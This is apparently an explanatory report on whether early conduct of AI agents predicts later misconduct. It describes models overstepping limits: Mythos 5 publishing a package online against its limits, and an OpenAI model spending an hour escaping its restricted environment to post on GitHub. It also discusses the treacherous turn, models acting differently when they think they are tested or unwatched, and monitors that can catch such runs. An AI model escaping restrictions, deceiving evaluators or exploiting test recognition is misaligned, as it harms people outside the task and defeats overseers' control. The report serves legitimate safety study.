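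The earliest evidence is in Mythos 5's record. The model reached the internet at action 30 and soon considered whether publishing the package would harm real people, but it decided the internet was probably simulated. It didn't succeed in publishing the package until about action 1,400, so a person reading the record had more than 1,300 actions to intervene.

Anthropic later paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions could affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. It did so in about 15% by action 250 and close to none when it published the package, so asking early would have revealed more. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence separately, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so at only 1% of its actions during the run. An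 owner could therefore ask a fresh copy of an agent, which isn't committed to a plan, to review the evidence.

Reminders also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of its limits immediately before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when three turns separated the reminder from the action.

Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem because none combined an exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the environment was real. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because an automated auditor tries to provoke misconduct.

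Suppose a situation like this comes up once in 1,000 hours of ordinary testing, and the agent misbehaves in 82% of such cases. The agent would have a 78% chance of completing 300 hours of ordinary testing without a violation, but only a 0.02% chance of completing five tests built around the situation without one. The five tests are much more informative, but testers can build them only if they have already thought of the situation.

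Such a situation can also arise without a configuration error. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a separate exercise by AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar problems with an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. During the NanoGPT speedrun contest, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so.

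Earlier models had given up when they met the same restriction. Their record was clean because they were less persistent or less capable, so it is not evidence that they, or a more capable model, would respect the limit if they could get past it. The early evidence in the new model's run was that it kept trying after the environment had blocked it.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. Steps that looked acceptable on their own could lead to a result nobody would have approved, so OpenAI began monitoring the whole run instead of judging each action separately.

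### The treacherous turn

Anthropic found no evidence that the models in its incidents had goals beyond their assigned tasks. An agent with such a goal might behave well because people are judging it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it the treacherous turn.

Bostrom imagines developers who keep an AI confined, observe its behaviour and release it if it seems friendly. An AI that shares their goals will behave well, but so will an AI with conflicting goals if it is intelligent enough to see that good behaviour will get it released. It will then act on its own goals once people can no longer stop it. Good behaviour during confinement therefore doesn't help us tell the two kinds of AI apart.

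The table gives a numerical example of the argument. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being misaligned, an aligned agent passes every test, and this agent has passed 20 tests.

| How a misaligned agent behaves in tests | Its chance of passing all 20 | Chance that this agent is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in 20% of tests | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them; misbehaves in 20% of the others | 67% | 6.9% |
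| Recognises every test and behaves well | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the tests have provided no information, and another 20,000 would not help.

For this to happen, several things must be true:

- The agent has a goal that conflicts with what its users intend, and the goal lasts long enough to plan around.
- It understands that people are judging it and that their judgement affects what it can do later.
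- It values the later opportunity enough to give up smaller gains now.
- It can distinguish tests from real opportunities and avoid mistakes while it waits.
- At some point, it gains more by acting than by continuing to wait.

Sceptics argue that developers would get some warning. Abilities usually improve gradually, and an agent that has just become able to plan a deception would probably be bad at it. Developers would then catch clumsy attempts before they faced skilful ones. But the warning helps only if developers find out what caused the attempts. If they simply train the agent until the attempts stop, they may have removed the goal behind them or only taught the agent to hide it better.

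Another objection is that a long deception requires unusual consistency. Hägele and colleagues found that models become less consistent as they work longer, which makes it less plausible that one could keep up a deception through thousands of tests without a slip. Their tasks did not test for hidden goals, though. Menon and colleagues point out that agents currently struggle to hold to a goal, which limits the risk from deception. Consistency may improve, and that would help a misaligned agent keep up a deception as well as make an aligned agent more reliable.

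Researchers can also look at evidence other than conduct, such as a model's internal activations. Anthropic examined these in Mythos 5 at 234 actions where the model described its environment as simulated. In 19% of these cases, Anthropic found signs that the model represented the environment as real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the method can produce false descriptions.

Researchers can test the argument, even though it can explain any amount of good behaviour. It predicts that an agent's conduct will depend on whether it thinks people are watching, which researchers can vary. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when promised that its operators would not see the reply, and in 13% otherwise. This is a small effect on what the model said, and Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal its actions, so it falls far short of a treacherous turn.

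Bostrom also describes a version without deception. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy may be helpful for years because that is the best method it has. If it later becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, it may do that instead. Its earlier conduct was sincere, but depended on the AI having no better option. OpenAI's earlier models are a mild example of how a lack of options can look like good conduct. They stopped at a barrier that a later model got past.

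### Tests that models recognise

Test recognition can distort results even when a model has no hidden goal. Anthropic warns that future models may recognise evaluations and behave better in them, which would make the models look safer than they are. But its own recreation of the incidents showed the opposite effect, with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 taking severely harmful actions only in runs where they correctly said that the environment was simulated.

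Anthropic treats the results with caution and warns against reading too much into the exact rates. A model that recognised the simulation may have done something it would not do to a real system, especially if the test contained obvious signs of being artificial. Anthropic also doesn't know how often the test's conditions arise in real use.

Recognizing a simulation doesn't fully excuse harmful behavior in it either, because models can also mistake real systems for simulations. Mythos 5 also said that it was in a simulation during the real incident. Suppose an agent takes harmful actions in 30% of the cases where it thinks its surroundings are simulated and in no others. If it mistakes a real system for a simulation 10% of the time, it will cause real harm in 3% of the cases where the system is real. A developer needs to measure both the 30% and the 10% figures, and the 10% figure is difficult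 to measure safely.

### When early conduct is informative

Short tests can predict later conduct if they resemble the later work. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in use. In replays of earlier incidents, its new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access. That is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, so the rule of three can't be used to estimate an upper limit on the rate of such attempts.

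A test that seems relevant can still predict poorly. Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in their standing instructions and a contradictory one in a user's message, then checked which they followed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the standing instructions, and both resisted drift well. Qwen3-235B ranked next on this test but often inherited drift, and some models that did very badly on the test resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B.

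Early misconduct usually predicts later conduct better than early good conduct does. Suppose 10% of agents are unreliable and commit a violation in 5% of hours, while the rest do so in 0.1% of hours. After ten clean hours, the chance that an agent is unreliable falls from 10% to 6%. After one hour with a violation, it rises from 10% to 85%, and about 78 clean hours would be needed to bring it back to 10%.

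The 2026 incidents also followed similar but milder ones. Anthropic had already reported that Mythos Preview searched for users' passwords in an unsafe way and that Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 13 cases from Mythos Preview's published safety documentation and seven from Opus 4.7's. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI considered a later incident involving a wiki another example of misconduct it had already documented. These earlier cases showed what kind of misconduct to expect, but not when it would happen or how serious it would be.

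Some agents do correct themselves. The research model in Anthropic's third incident eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it off limits and stopped. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, half the runs would stop within about 120 actions. If instead the runs that continued through one stretch also continued through the next, most might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, so an owner shouldn't count on an agent correcting itself.

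An alarm may also be false. Anthropic's filters for dangerous security work would have flagged more than 40% of the actions in each of the three incidents, including many before the model reached the internet. They would have stopped the attacks, but also the permitted exercise, because the assigned task was to break into a target. OpenAI's monitor pauses a suspicious run and lets the user decide whether to continue it. A warning too weak to justify stopping a run can still justify pausing it or having an engineer review it.
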